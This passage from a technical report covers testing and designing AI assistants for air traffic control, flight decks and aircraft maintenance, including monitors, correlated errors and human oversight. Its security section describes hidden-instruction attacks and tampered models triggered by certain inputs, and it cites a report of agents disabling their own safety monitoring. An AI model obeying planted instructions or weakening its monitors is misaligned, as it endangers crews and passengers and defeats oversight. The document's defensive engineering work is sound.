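A better test would give the assistant a few hundred diversions for which experienced crews had already listed the acceptable airports, and count how often it recommends an airport that is not on the list. The tester should then add a notice closing the recommended runway and run the case again. If the recommendation stays the same, the assistant has probably ignored the notice.

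### Finding faults and procedures

A model's maintenance knowledge of one aircraft type is poor evidence of its knowledge of another. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 7,000 multiple-choice questions covering twelve aircraft types. The best model scored 69% overall, but 82% on the mechanical systems of the Airbus A320 and only 54% on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. An applicant should report results separately for every aircraft type in the operational domain.

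The models also had to judge whether a fault description matched an entry in the manual. Three-quarters of the pairs were mismatches, so a program that always answered "no match" would have scored 75%. Eight of the thirteen models scored lower, including the model that had done best on the multiple-choice questions, which scored 63%.

Fault isolation, or narrowing a symptom down to its cause, often takes several steps. Zhang and colleagues gave models the histories of 50 real cases and asked for the next likely causes. In one of their cases, a crew's radar showed bad weather in a clear sky. Mechanics replaced the control panel and the transceiver, but the fault returned, and they then found burn marks where the antenna met its drive unit. The best score on the test was 58 out of 100. Fifty cases are too few to separate models with similar scores, but the result does not support skipping the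 manual's troubleshooting steps.

*Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that searches the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172. It stores each page as an image, which keeps diagrams and tables intact, and passes the five pages that best match a question to GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 400 test questions, which two researchers and two certified technicians checked.

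| Type of question | Right page ranked first | Right page in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 74% | 95% |
| Diagrams | 47% | 84% |
| Cautions and safety notes | 78% | 95% |
| Specifications | 78% | 100% |
| All | 69% | 93% |

Mechanics' real questions may be harder than those a model writes while reading the manual, because the model is likely to use the manual's words, whereas a mechanic may search for a "washer" that the manufacturer calls a "spacer". Five pages may also be too few. Ha and colleagues cite a job on an Airbus A320 anti-skid connector that required 62 sections of the manual.

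### Approved procedures and invented ones

The most worrying result in the Cessna study came from a question about removing a radio antenna. The procedure was on page 337, but the search returned page 338, which had only a diagram, and four other wrong pages. GPT-4.1 then invented a procedure from the diagrams. The manual tells the mechanic to switch off the master switch, remove four screws, and pull the antenna away to disconnect the cable. The invented version began with the cable and omitted the master switch.

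Similarity scores are as poor a guide here as they were for controllers' replies. Answers in the Cessna study averaged 87% on one such measure, but an answer that gave the exact torque range scored slightly below average, probably because it was longer than the reference answer.

The tester should check procedures step by step against the cited page. The answer must include every step on that page, in the same order, and add none. The tester should also remove the correct page from the collection and repeat the question. The assistant then passes only if it says it cannot find an approved procedure.

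Maintenance manuals usually leave out details of common tools, such as wrench sizes, and *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (2026) proposes an assistant that suggests them. This could save time, but a mechanic who sees a suggested tool beside an approved step may assume that the manufacturer approved both. Tests should check whether mechanics can tell which parts of the assistant's advice came from the manual.

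EASA's account of the August 2025 presentation gives no test results for the Lufthansa Group's troubleshooting assistant. According to Computer & Automation's *How legally compliant is AI in maintenance?*, TÜV SÜD assessed Lufthansa Industry Solutions' assistant for legal compliance, which does not show a mechanic how often the assistant finds the fault.

A model that drafts work records may add details that are missing from the mechanic's notes, which is dangerous because a record is evidence of what someone did. For example, the notes may say "replaced half-inch tube, leak check OK", and the manual may give a torque of 450 to 500 inch-pounds. The model might then write that the mechanic tightened the fitting to 475 inch-pounds, which is plausible and within limits but which nobody measured. Testers can check for this by deleting one fact at a time from complete notes, such as a serial number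 or a torque reading, and confirming that the draft leaves a blank. Errors could also spread if another AI tool, such as Lufthansa Technik's software for finding repeated defects, later analyses the records.

### Inspection photographs

Mechanics inspect the inside of an engine with a borescope, a thin camera inserted through a small opening. A model could mark possible cracks in these images or in ordinary photographs of the aircraft's surface. To test it, evaluators need more reliable evidence of which parts are cracked than the images provide, such as an examination of the parts after removal. If they only compare the model's answers with a person's reading of the same images, they will score the model as correct when both miss a crack.

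Results should be broken down by crack size, because a high average may come mostly from large, obvious cracks. The smallest test that can show with 95% confidence that the assistant finds at least 90% of cracks of a given size uses 29 cracks, and the assistant must find all of them (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If 2% of parts are cracked, collecting 29 cracked parts would take about 1,450 ordinary inspections, and collecting 29 for each size would take more. Scrapped parts are a quicker source, but their damage may be unusually easy to see.

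The sample should also include images showing dirt, glare, scratches and old repairs that resemble cracks. All images of a given engine should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the model may recognise a blade it saw in training, and its score will be a poor measure of how it performs on new engines.

Tests need separate limits for missed cracks and false alarms because the two errors do different kinds of harm. A missed crack can lead to a failure in flight, while a false alarm usually wastes time and money, though a mechanic who sees too many false alarms may start to dismiss correct ones. A single accuracy figure would let a developer make up for missed cracks by reducing false alarms.

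### What a "no defect" answer is worth

Suppose the maintenance assistant examines photographs of 10,000 turbine blades, 2% of which are cracked. Suppose also that it detects 90% of the cracked blades and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones.

| | Assistant reports a crack | Assistant reports no defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked blades | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound blades | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
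| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,330 blades that the assistant clears, 20 are cracked, or about one in 470. The chance of a crack before the inspection was one in 50, so clearance lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Of the 670 blades it flags, only 180, or 27%, are cracked.

The assistant's overall accuracy is (180 + 9,310) ÷ 10,000 = 94.9%. A useless program that always answered "no defect" would be 98% accurate.

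In general, if *p* is the share of parts that are cracked (the prevalence), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a cleared part is cracked is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The same assistant's answer is therefore worth much less when defects are common.

| Share of blades that are cracked | Cleared blades that are cracked | Alarms that are real |
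|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 9,500 | 2% |
| 2% | 1 in 470 | 27% |
| 20%, for example in a faulty batch | 1 in 39 | 82% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that a model's "no defect" answers are right 99.99% of the time on a fleet where cracks are very rare, but mostly because there are so few cracks to miss. The applicant should report *d* and *f* from the test, then use the prevalence of cracks in the fleet concerned to calculate how likely an answer is to be right.

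The remaining risk adds up across an engine's many blades. If the assistant clears all 60 blades in a stage and the cases are independent, the chance that at least one is cracked is still about 12%. It would rarely clear all 60, because it would raise an average of four alarms per stage, three of them false.

The developer could make the assistant more sensitive. If it detected 98% of cracked blades and raised false alarms on 20% of sound ones, it would miss only four cracks in 10,000 blades instead of 20, but mechanics would have to re-inspect 2,156 blades instead of 670. The extra work may be worthwhile for a part whose failure could destroy an engine, but not for a cabin panel. Both settings miss some cracks, which supports the rule in the assistant's definition that nobody may use it to rule out damage.

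### Missing, late and conflicting inputs

A model can do well with each type of input separately and still combine them badly. Li and colleagues note that many multimodal models assume every input is present and can perform significantly worse when one is missing. They suggest giving unreliable inputs less weight, training models with some inputs removed, and reconstructing missing inputs from context. Reconstruction is risky in safety-related work. If a photograph fails to load and the model infers what it probably showed, a mechanic could mistake the guess for an observation.

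Unsynchronised clocks can make an effect appear to come before its cause. Suppose the records show a pump's pressure falling at 14:03:05 and a valve closing at 14:03:10. If the valve's clock is ten seconds fast, the valve actually closed first and may have caused the pressure drop. For a model that listens to taxi communications and also uses surface tracks, a five-second offset misplaces an aircraft moving at 20 knots by about 50 metres, which could be the difference between holding short of the runway and being on it.

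A model can also let one input override good evidence from another. A fault message may name the left hydraulic system, for example, while a photograph shows fluid leaking from the right. The message and the leak could have different causes, so the assistant should report the conflict rather than pick one. *SIRIS* (2026) cites research in which AI agents recognised a conflict but adopted the corrupted information anyway. The tester should therefore score the final recommendation as well as any warning in the explanation.

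Evaluators can also easily overestimate how much a model uses its sensor data. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (2026) describes a model that reads A320 flight-recorder data. The model attributed one hard landing to a late, abrupt flare (the raising of the nose just before touchdown), and plots of the data supported this. But a late flare is a common explanation for a hard landing, so the model might have given it without relying on the data. A stronger test would be to edit the recording so that the flare is normal and something else has changed, then check whether the explanation changes too.

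The tester starts with cases that the maintenance assistant gets right, then removes, delays or corrupts each input, one at a time.

| Input | Remove | Delay | Corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault messages | Delete the main message | Shift its time by 30 seconds | Change "left" to "right" |
| Photographs | Leave out the image | Use one from before the last repair | Blur the damaged area |
| Flight-recorder data | Blank one channel | Shift one channel by 30 seconds | Freeze a sensor at one value |
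| Manual pages | Remove the right page | Use the previous revision | Use the page for another variant |

The assistant passes a case if it identifies the problem and either withholds its answer or gives one that the remaining evidence supports. It fails if it gives a wrong answer without a warning or cites a photograph it never received. A right answer without a warning should also count as a failure, because the assistant may have guessed.

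Some changes cannot be detected from the inputs alone. Even an expert could not tell that an undated photograph of the same part is old. The tester should give the assistant the dates, revision numbers and aircraft details that it would have in service, and ask a mechanic to confirm that each altered case is detectable. Undetectable cases are still useful because they show which errors other parts of the system have to prevent.

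Four inputs and three changes make 12 combinations. If the assistant passes all 59 cases in a combination, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 5% of such cases, so the full test needs 12 × 59 = 708 altered cases. The tester should mix these with unaltered cases, because otherwise an assistant that always warned of a problem would pass. Some tests should also make inputs fail together if they share a cause of failure. On the flight deck, for example, losing the data link could stop updates to both the notices and the weather.

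## Designing the system so that model errors are caught

Testing measures how often a model is wrong but does not stop a wrong answer from reaching a controller, pilot or mechanic. To keep wrong answers from reaching them, developers use ordinary software, separate sources of data and limits on what the model can do. Each protection catches some kinds of error but has a drawback, usually false alarms, delay or a less useful product.

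### Checking answers against known facts

Free text is hard for software to check, so the developer should have the model fill in fixed fields where possible. For the taxi listener, these would be the call sign, route, holding point and runway in each message. Luvini and colleagues, whose radio monitor compares calls with aircraft tracks, used software that blocks any word fragment that would break the required format.

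The output format needs a value for "unreadable". If it allows only runways 27 left and 27 right, a model that receives only static will still return one of them.

Ordinary code can then check whether the call sign belongs to an aircraft at the airport, whether the taxiways connect, and whether the holding point protects the named runway. The call sign check would catch nearly all random errors. If an airline has four flights on the frequency, all with three-digit numbers, a random replacement for one number would match one of the other three only 0.3% of the time. But real errors tend to produce similar numbers, so "two seven one" is more likely to become "two one seven" than "eight four six". The check is therefore weakest when two similar call signs are active, which is also when a mix-up is most likely.

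The developer also has to decide what the system does with a call sign that is not on the list. Changing it to the closest active one will often be right, but it can hide an error that would otherwise be obvious. Luvini and colleagues' system keeps an unconfirmed call sign only if the controller and pilot both use it consistently, and discards messages that it cannot match to an aircraft. In the listener, a discarded message would look the same as a correct readback, so the display should mark it "not checked".

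These checks are reliable only if their data is accurate. Luvini and colleagues took their airport layout from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit. That is reasonable for research, but an airport would need an approved map and someone to update it whenever construction closes a taxiway. Otherwise, the software might reject correct instructions or accept a route through a construction area.

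### Rules that run alongside the model

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a model's inputs or outputs in operation and can block them. Luvini and colleagues wrote their monitor's rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. Their rule that a matching readback must follow a descent instruction within 30 seconds has the form

G(instruction → F≤30 readback).

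G means "at every point in the recording", and F≤30 means "at some point in the next 30 seconds".

The monitor treats the readback rule as inconclusive until a readback arrives or the 30-second deadline passes. It also rechecks the rules when no new data arrive, because a missing readback produces no message to trigger a check. ICAO's procedures require the readback but set no deadline, so the team had to choose one. A shorter deadline would give earlier warnings but would also flag crews who were merely slow.

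Rules are especially useful when they combine several data sources. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had received an instruction to climb from its collision-avoidance system while the controller was telling them to descend. The radio transcript alone does not show this conflict. When Luvini and colleagues replayed a reconstruction that included the collision-avoidance data and aircraft tracks, their monitor raised its main alerts 31 and 29 seconds before the collision. The test favoured the monitor, because the team chose an accident in which people had broken written procedures.

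Developers can trace and verify such rules by conventional methods, but a wrong record from the language model can still produce a wrong verdict. The recorded traffic covered only 37.6% of the routine message types in the system's vocabulary, so most remain untested on real calls. The rules' speed also needs testing, because a check typically took 0.12 seconds but the slowest took 2.54 seconds, longer than the listener's whole time limit.

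The flight-deck assistant could use a much simpler monitor. Many notices carry a standard code for their subject and condition, such as a closed runway. A few lines of software could check that every notice coded as a runway closure appears in the summary. This would catch the most obvious dangerous omissions, but could miss a notice that closes a whole airport without mentioning its runway.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) points out that monitors of language models have access to the model's outputs and a few internal signals, such as probabilities, but not to its full reasoning. They can find an answer that breaks a rule, but they cannot establish that the model reached a permitted answer for a good reason.

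### Linking answers to approved text

If every statement in a summary links to its source, software can confirm that the source exists, is current and contains the quoted words. This catches an invented runway closure, but it does not catch the model misreading a real notice, because the link will still work.

Copying text from the manual is safer than having the model paraphrase it. In the Cessna study, GPT-4.1 invented a procedure for removing an antenna after the search returned the wrong pages. If the model could only select a page, and ordinary software displayed the manufacturer's steps, the mechanic might get the wrong procedure but not an invented one. However, the mechanic would have to read the manual's wording without the short explanation that makes a language model attractive.

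Links also don't help the crew find omissions, since a missing statement has no link to check. The flight-deck assistant should list every notice that its summary did not use, under a heading such as "not summarised". If 32 of 40 notices are listed there, the crew has saved little reading, but can see which notices the model left out.

### What a second checker adds

Another approach is to add a second checker and hope that it catches what the first one misses. If each misses 1% of wrong readbacks and their misses are independent, both miss

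1% × 1% = 0.01%.

Now assume that a tenth of each checker's misses have a cause that affects both, such as static over the runway number. Those shared misses make up 0.1% of wrong readbacks. The checkers can also both miss by coincidence, so the total is

0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.108%.

The result for the pair is now almost 11 times worse than the one from the simple multiplication. The table shows the same calculation for the example airport's 10,950 wrong readbacks a year.

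| Share of misses with a common cause | Wrong readbacks that both miss | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 2 |
| 10% | 0.108% | 12 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 55 |
| All | 1% | 110 |

A third checker with the same weakness would hardly help. If the static makes all three fail, they would still miss about 11 wrong readbacks a year.

A second checker also changes the number of false alerts. If each checker raises a false alert on 1% of correct readbacks, and either can alert the controller, the airport could have nearly 60 false alerts a day instead of 30. Requiring both to agree would remove most of these, but the system would then miss an error whenever either checker missed it. This would happen with nearly 2% of errors if the checkers' misses are independent.

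Applicants should measure how often two checkers miss the same error instead of assuming that they fail independently. In a test with 3,000 wrong readbacks, two independent checkers that each miss 1% would probably have no misses in common, since the expected number is 0.3. If both miss the same three readbacks, the applicant should use the observed rate of 0.1% in the safety assessment, not the 0.01% expected under independence, and look for the cause.

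### Why two language models may fail together

Models from two different companies can still fail from a common cause, because the companies train them on much of the same public text and use similar methods. The models in a listening system would also receive the same bad audio, and two flight-deck models might receive the same outdated notice.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models tended to have more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The models are now old, but this trend gives little reason to expect better models to make more independent errors.

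A system that runs two models and raises an alert when they disagree exposes an error if only one model is wrong, or if they are wrong in different ways. If both report "two seven left" when the pilot said "two seven right", the system treats their agreement as confirmation.

Polling several models doesn't necessarily catch their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the others often outvoted it because they made the same mistake.

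Checking a model's confidence will not reliably catch its errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all answered six of 46 difficult questions incorrectly, generally with high confidence. The sample is too small to show how common such errors are.

These studies used multiple-choice questions, where one wrong option may seem especially plausible. Summaries can be wrong in many more ways, so two models might make the same error less often. Choosing between "left" and "right" is more like answering a multiple-choice question.

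A model that reviews another model's work can miss mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models for this reason.

The second channel should therefore use different data as well as a different method. For the listener, it could be a surface-surveillance alarm that warns when an aircraft enters a runway without permission. It does not depend on the audio, so it could also help in a case like Haneda, but it usually acts later, when the aircraft is already moving the wrong way. For the maintenance assistant, an ultrasonic test could find some cracks that a photograph does not show, though it takes more time and equipment.

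Even these channels can share a power supply, a clock or a display. If the radar alarm and the listener send their alerts to the same screen, a frozen screen blocks both.

### When the model is late or unavailable

The listener needs a timer that does not depend on the model. The timer starts when the readback ends and shows "not checked" if no answer arrives within two seconds. A valid alert that arrives a second later would count as late under the requirement, but the display should still show it, because the aircraft may not have reached the holding point.

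A service that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. At the example airport, this would leave an average of 15 taxi instructions unchecked per day, but outages tend to come in blocks. If one begins during a busy period, controllers could lose the listener for hundreds of consecutive instructions.

Controllers also need to know when the listener has stopped working, because silence normally means it found no error. The system can send itself a recorded test call every few seconds and turn on a warning light if the expected answer does not arrive. This uses some computing capacity, and the developer must keep the test calls separate from real traffic.

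NASA recommends circuit breakers, which stop an AI function when it violates a safety limit. For example, an AI system that checks radio readbacks might switch itself off if it fails to answer five of the last 20. Without such a rule, it could alternate between working and failing, and controllers would not know which readbacks it had checked. But if the limit is too strict, a brief burst of static will turn off a useful system.

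The fallback should be simple enough to work when the main system does not. For the flight-deck assistant, it could be the original notices, stored on the aircraft and sorted by airport. For the maintenance assistant, it could be a local copy of the manual with its normal index. A smaller language model hosted by the same cloud supplier would be a poor fallback, because an outage or a broken data link could disable both models.

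### Letting the model decline to answer

A model can also avoid errors by abstaining, or withholding an answer, when it is too uncertain. Leading models differ greatly in how often they do this. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Omniscience, a test with 3,000 factual questions. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed, out of those it did not answer correctly. The October figures in the table are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures are from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

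| Model | Month in 2026 | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

For every 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gave 58 correct answers and about five wrong ones, and declined to answer about 37. A model with the same accuracy but a 59% guessing rate would give about 25 wrong answers.

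The test measures recall of facts, so a model that often guesses might still perform well when given a notice or manual page. An applicant should run a similar test on the actual task, using questions that the supplied documents do not answer.

The surrounding software can also withhold some answers. NASA suggests generating several answers and checking whether they agree, showing the user the top few candidates, or passing uncertain cases to a person. Generating several answers takes more time and computing, and comparing them won't catch an error the model makes every time, such as misreading a notice in the same way.

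A listening system that abstained on all but the easiest 10% of calls might make almost no errors, but it would hardly help the controller. Applicants should therefore report how often the system abstains as well as its error rate, especially for calls that controllers also find difficult.

### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction uses a model's probabilities to produce a set of possible answers with a known chance of including the right one. Li and colleagues, who proposed AviationLMM, cite a related method as a path to certifiable outputs in high-stakes uses. For the listener, a 90% guarantee on the runway would work like this:

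1. The developer collects 999 recorded calls for which people have identified the correct runway.
2. For each call, the model assigns a probability to every runway at the airport. The call's score is 1 minus the probability of the correct runway, so a high score means the model did badly.
3. Software sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest as the cut-off. Say this is 0.80.
4. For a new call, the software keeps every runway with a score of 0.80 or less, that is, a probability of at least 0.20.

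If the new call comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 900, and when it is, the set includes the correct runway. This holds even for a poor model, although its sets are larger.

If the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to runway 27 left, 0.25 to 27 right and 0.05 to runway 33, the software keeps both 27 left and 27 right. Because two runways remain, the listener shows "not checked".

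The guarantee holds on average over all calls, but not necessarily for the calls the listener answers. Suppose that out of 1,000 calls, 800 produce a single runway and are answered, while 200 produce several. The method allows 100 of the 1,000 sets to omit the correct runway, and all 100 could be among the 800. The listener would then be wrong on 12.5% of the calls it answered, so a tester has to measure the error rate on those calls directly.

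A 99.9% guarantee is possible with the same 999 recordings, but the cut-off would then be the worst score among them. One badly garbled recording could make the software keep nearly every runway as a candidate on most calls, so the listener would almost always abstain.

The method depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the recorded and new calls together would not change their statistical pattern. Moving the listener to another airport breaks this assumption, and so can a new radio, a change in the mix of airlines or an emergency that makes crews speak differently. When it fails, the software still produces sets that look just as trustworthy, but the 90% figure is no longer justified.

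Changing the model's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most probable answers, can have the same effect. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. In the example above, 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become about 0.88, 0.11 and less than 0.01. 27 left is now the only answer that passes the old cut-off, so the listener reports it as certain, although the audio and the model's weights have not changed.

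*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured this effect on eight small models. On one set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the target was 90% coverage, meaning that the answers returned for each question should include the right one 90% of the time. When the settings matched those used for calibration, average coverage was 90.2%. When the temperature or the numerical precision of the weights differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%. The effect varied greatly between models and tasks, and some mismatches caused little harm.

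The developer should therefore calibrate the final system on its operational computer, with its final settings. If several settings are possible, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating each one and using the most cautious cut-off. This preserves the guarantee for those settings but produces larger sets and more abstentions. It does not protect against conditions for which the system was not calibrated.

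Conformal prediction suits the listener because an airport has few runways. For the flight-deck assistant, the developer could apply it to narrow questions, such as whether each runway is open, rather than to a whole summary.

### Protecting the system from attack

Error rates measured in ordinary operation do not apply to attacks. A failure rate of one input in a million is reassuring if inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker can search for an input that causes a failure and send it. An attacker may also choose an input that defeats both checkers.

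The Aerospace Industries Association warned in *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (February 2024) that standards groups were addressing accidental errors in AI but not deliberate attacks. Guidance at the time did not protect against data poisoning, in which someone alters training data to change a model's behaviour. Aircraft already had security standards, but individual ground applications had no equivalent, which would have affected both the listener and the maintenance assistant. The association asked the groups behind the planned machine-learning standard, ED-324, to cover attacks in its first issue. An applicant should check whether it does when it is published.

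| Threat | Possible effect | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| False radio call | The listener records an impostor's instruction as the controller's | Take instructions directly from the controller's microphone | Pilots' calls still arrive by open radio |
| Corrupted data feed | A false aircraft position or an altered notice enters the system | Signed data, age limits and comparison with another source | A genuine source can send wrong data |
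| Instructions hidden in a document | The model follows them and changes its summary | Approved sources, removal of hidden text, fixed output fields | The model may still be misled within its permitted format |
| Supplier compromise | An altered model behaves normally until it meets certain inputs | Signed files, checks on every component, a trusted older version | A signature cannot reveal tampering before the supplier signed |

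Hidden instructions are a particular problem for language models because the developer's instructions and the document's contents reach the model together as text, and the model has no dependable way to tell which words to obey. Filters catch some of these attacks, but the designer should assume that one will eventually get through. The fields and permissions that the system allows then limit the damage.

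Security measures can also make a system less available. If the maintenance assistant rejects every file without a valid signature, an expired certificate could leave mechanics without it overnight. They could still use a local manual if the developer had included one as a fallback.

NASA also recommends a plan for responding to a compromised component. An airline should be able to disconnect the supplier, return to an earlier version and find out which answers the altered model produced. The earlier version must still work with the current manuals and data feeds, so someone has to maintain and test it even when it is not in use.

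### Enforcing permissions outside the model

Developers can prompt a model never to transmit on the radio, but the model may misinterpret that instruction, or a hidden instruction may override it. If the model that listens to the radio has no connection to the transmitter, neither failure can cause a transmission.

In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). The monitor, its settings and its logs should therefore be kept where the model cannot change them.

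The maintenance assistant might need to read manuals and draft work records. The developer can give it read-only access to the manuals and a separate folder for drafts, but no access to the official records. After a mechanic approves a draft, ordinary software moves it to the official system. The software should check that the mechanic approved that exact text, because otherwise the assistant could change a torque value between approval and filing.

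NASA calls for approval gates like this one whenever AI agents take actions. These gates slow the work down, and someone who has to approve hundreds of drafts a day may stop reading them. The developer can reduce this burden by limiting the actions the assistant can request. Every new permission also needs its own hazard assessment, even if the model stays the same.

### Errors that pass every check

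Rule-based checks miss some model errors because the output is plausible and well formed. Suppose a controller says "hold short of runway two seven left", the pilot reads back "two seven right", and the model transcribes both as "left". The call sign is active, both runways exist, the route is valid, and the two transcripts match, so the controller gets no alert about the incorrect readback.

The flight-deck assistant can make a similar error with a notice that closes a runway "except for arrivals with prior permission". If it reports that the runway is available and includes a working link to the right notice, its summary will pass both a format check and a source check. The maintenance assistant might cite a current manual page for a fault that fits the symptoms but is not the one the aircraft has.

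Developers can estimate how many model errors go undetected by planting errors in correct outputs. They replace one runway, date or part with another valid one and count how many of these changes the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 80% and the model makes an error of this kind in one case in 1,000, about one case in 5,000 will contain an undetected error. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble the model's real ones, so developers should base them on failures from earlier tests.

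Better monitors would catch more errors, but they need information that distinguishes the wrong answer from the right one. For a misheard runway, this could be a second recording from a clearer receiver or the aircraft's later movement. Without such information in time, more software checks will not help. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) also treats runtime monitoring as necessary but not a substitute for the evidence that developers gather before and after deployment. The remaining errors count against the system's error budget, unless a person with access to the original audio, notice or part catches them in time.

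## Setting the roles of controllers, pilots and mechanics

When automated checks cannot catch an error, applicants usually rely on a person to catch it. This "human in the loop" then becomes part of the safety argument and needs evidence like any other part. EASA told Asia-Pacific authorities that placing a person in the loop is not enough, and suggested asking whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) summarises research that supports this caution. A person can keep formal authority to decide while the system changes what they pay attention to and how confident they feel.

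*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic control, found that controllers' current tools are not completely dependable, but the work is still safe because controllers know where they can trust each tool and how to work around it. However, these tools leave most of the job to the controller. They predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts but do not suggest what to do, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Controllers therefore practise the whole task every day, which they might not do with a more capable assistant.

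Human checking also cannot make up for a bad system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) advises organisations not to deploy an automated decision system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. Its advice concerns decisions about individuals, but it fits the flight-deck assistant too. If crews have to correct the summary on most flights, the developer should fix the assistant before relying on crews to catch its errors.

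### What the person needs

A person can catch a model's error only if they have enough time, information from a source other than the model, the skill to use that information, the authority to disagree, and a workload light enough to let them check.

| Need | Ground controller | Airline crew | Mechanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A few seconds before the aircraft reaches the holding point | A few minutes before committing to an airport | Enough to finish the manual's procedure before departure |
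| Independent information | The readback itself and a view of the aircraft | The original notices and weather reports | The part and the current manual |
| Competence | Catching wrong readbacks by ear | Reading notices without a summary | Finding faults without suggestions |
| Authority | Dismissing an alert, or correcting a pilot without one | Choosing an airport the assistant ranked low | Inspecting elsewhere or refusing to release the aircraft |
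| Workload | Few false alerts at busy times | One pilot free to read while the other flies | No other job competing for the inspection time |

An applicant can test many of these needs by timing the tasks involved. Suppose a crew has five minutes to choose an airport, and there are 40 notices that take 15 seconds each to read. Reading them all takes ten minutes, so a procedure that requires this will fail. Reading only the eight for the chosen airport takes two minutes, which is realistic if one pilot has nothing more urgent to do.

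People can lose information that is independent of the AI even if no one removes it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which uses air traffic control as an example, notes that AI can predict aircraft trajectories so that controllers no longer need to simulate them mentally. This saves effort, but controllers also rely on that mental picture to notice when a prediction looks wrong.

European law protects the crew's role better than the controller's. The certification specifications for large aeroplanes require a flight deck that helps crews avoid and manage errors. EASA acknowledges that the air traffic rules contain no equivalent requirement for equipment design, although a provider's safety assessment must cover the people affected by a change. The airport would therefore have to write its own human-factors requirements for the listener, using guidance from EUROCONTROL and the SESAR research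 programme.

### A break-even test for the taxi listener

Let *q*₀ be the share of wrong readbacks that the controller misses without the listener. Once the listener is in use, let *m* be the share that it misses and *q*₁ the share that the controller misses by ear. If these misses are independent and the controller acts on every correct alert, an error gets through only when both miss it. The listener therefore helps only if

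*m* × *q*₁ < *q*₀.

At the example airport, *q*₀ is 40% and *m* may be up to 10%. Even if controllers stopped listening to readbacks altogether, at most 10% of errors would get through while the listener was working. Complacency could waste much of the benefit but could not make the airport worse off than before, except during an outage, when it would be dangerous.

The result is different in a tower where controllers already catch nearly all wrong readbacks. If they miss only 5%, the break-even value of *q*₁ is 5% ÷ 10% = 50%. The table applies this to 10,950 wrong readbacks a year.

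| Situation in the careful tower | Share of the listener's misses that the controller also misses | Errors that get through | Number a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listener | Not applicable | 5% | 548 |
| Controllers as careful as before | 5% | 0.5% | 55 |
| Complacent controllers, independent misses | 30% | 3% | 329 |
| Complacent controllers, correlated misses | 60% | 6% | 657 |
| Controllers no longer listening | 100% | 10% | 1,095 |

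Correlated misses weaken this pair just as they weaken two automated checkers. A controller who misses 30% of all wrong readbacks might miss 60% of those that the listener misses, and the tower would be worse off with the listener than without it. This is another reason to measure *q*₀ at the individual tower, because a national average could make the listener look safe at towers where it would do harm.

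False alarms add another way to fail, because controllers who see many of them start to dismiss alerts. If *a* is the share of correct alerts that controllers dismiss, the share of errors that get through becomes

*q*₁ × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*].

If controllers are complacent, misses are independent and controllers dismiss one correct alert in ten, this is 0.3 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 5.7%. Dismissing even that few alerts turns the improvement from 5% to 3% into a rise from 5% to 5.7%.

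False alarms also take up time. MITRE's simulation produced 270 a day. If each took ten seconds, controllers would spend 45 minutes a day on them. If controllers repeated the instruction after each one, the extra readbacks would contain two or three errors a day.

### Experiments on over-reliance and takeover

Only tests with people can show how much *q*₁ rises. The closest evidence for the flight-deck assistant comes from *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), in which pilots chose diversion airports with or without AI support. In one scenario, the AI and the airline's stated preference both favoured Hanover, but traffic, which the system did not take into account, made it a poor choice. One of eight pilots without AI support chose Hanover, compared with six, four and three of eight pilots using each of three versions of the AI support.

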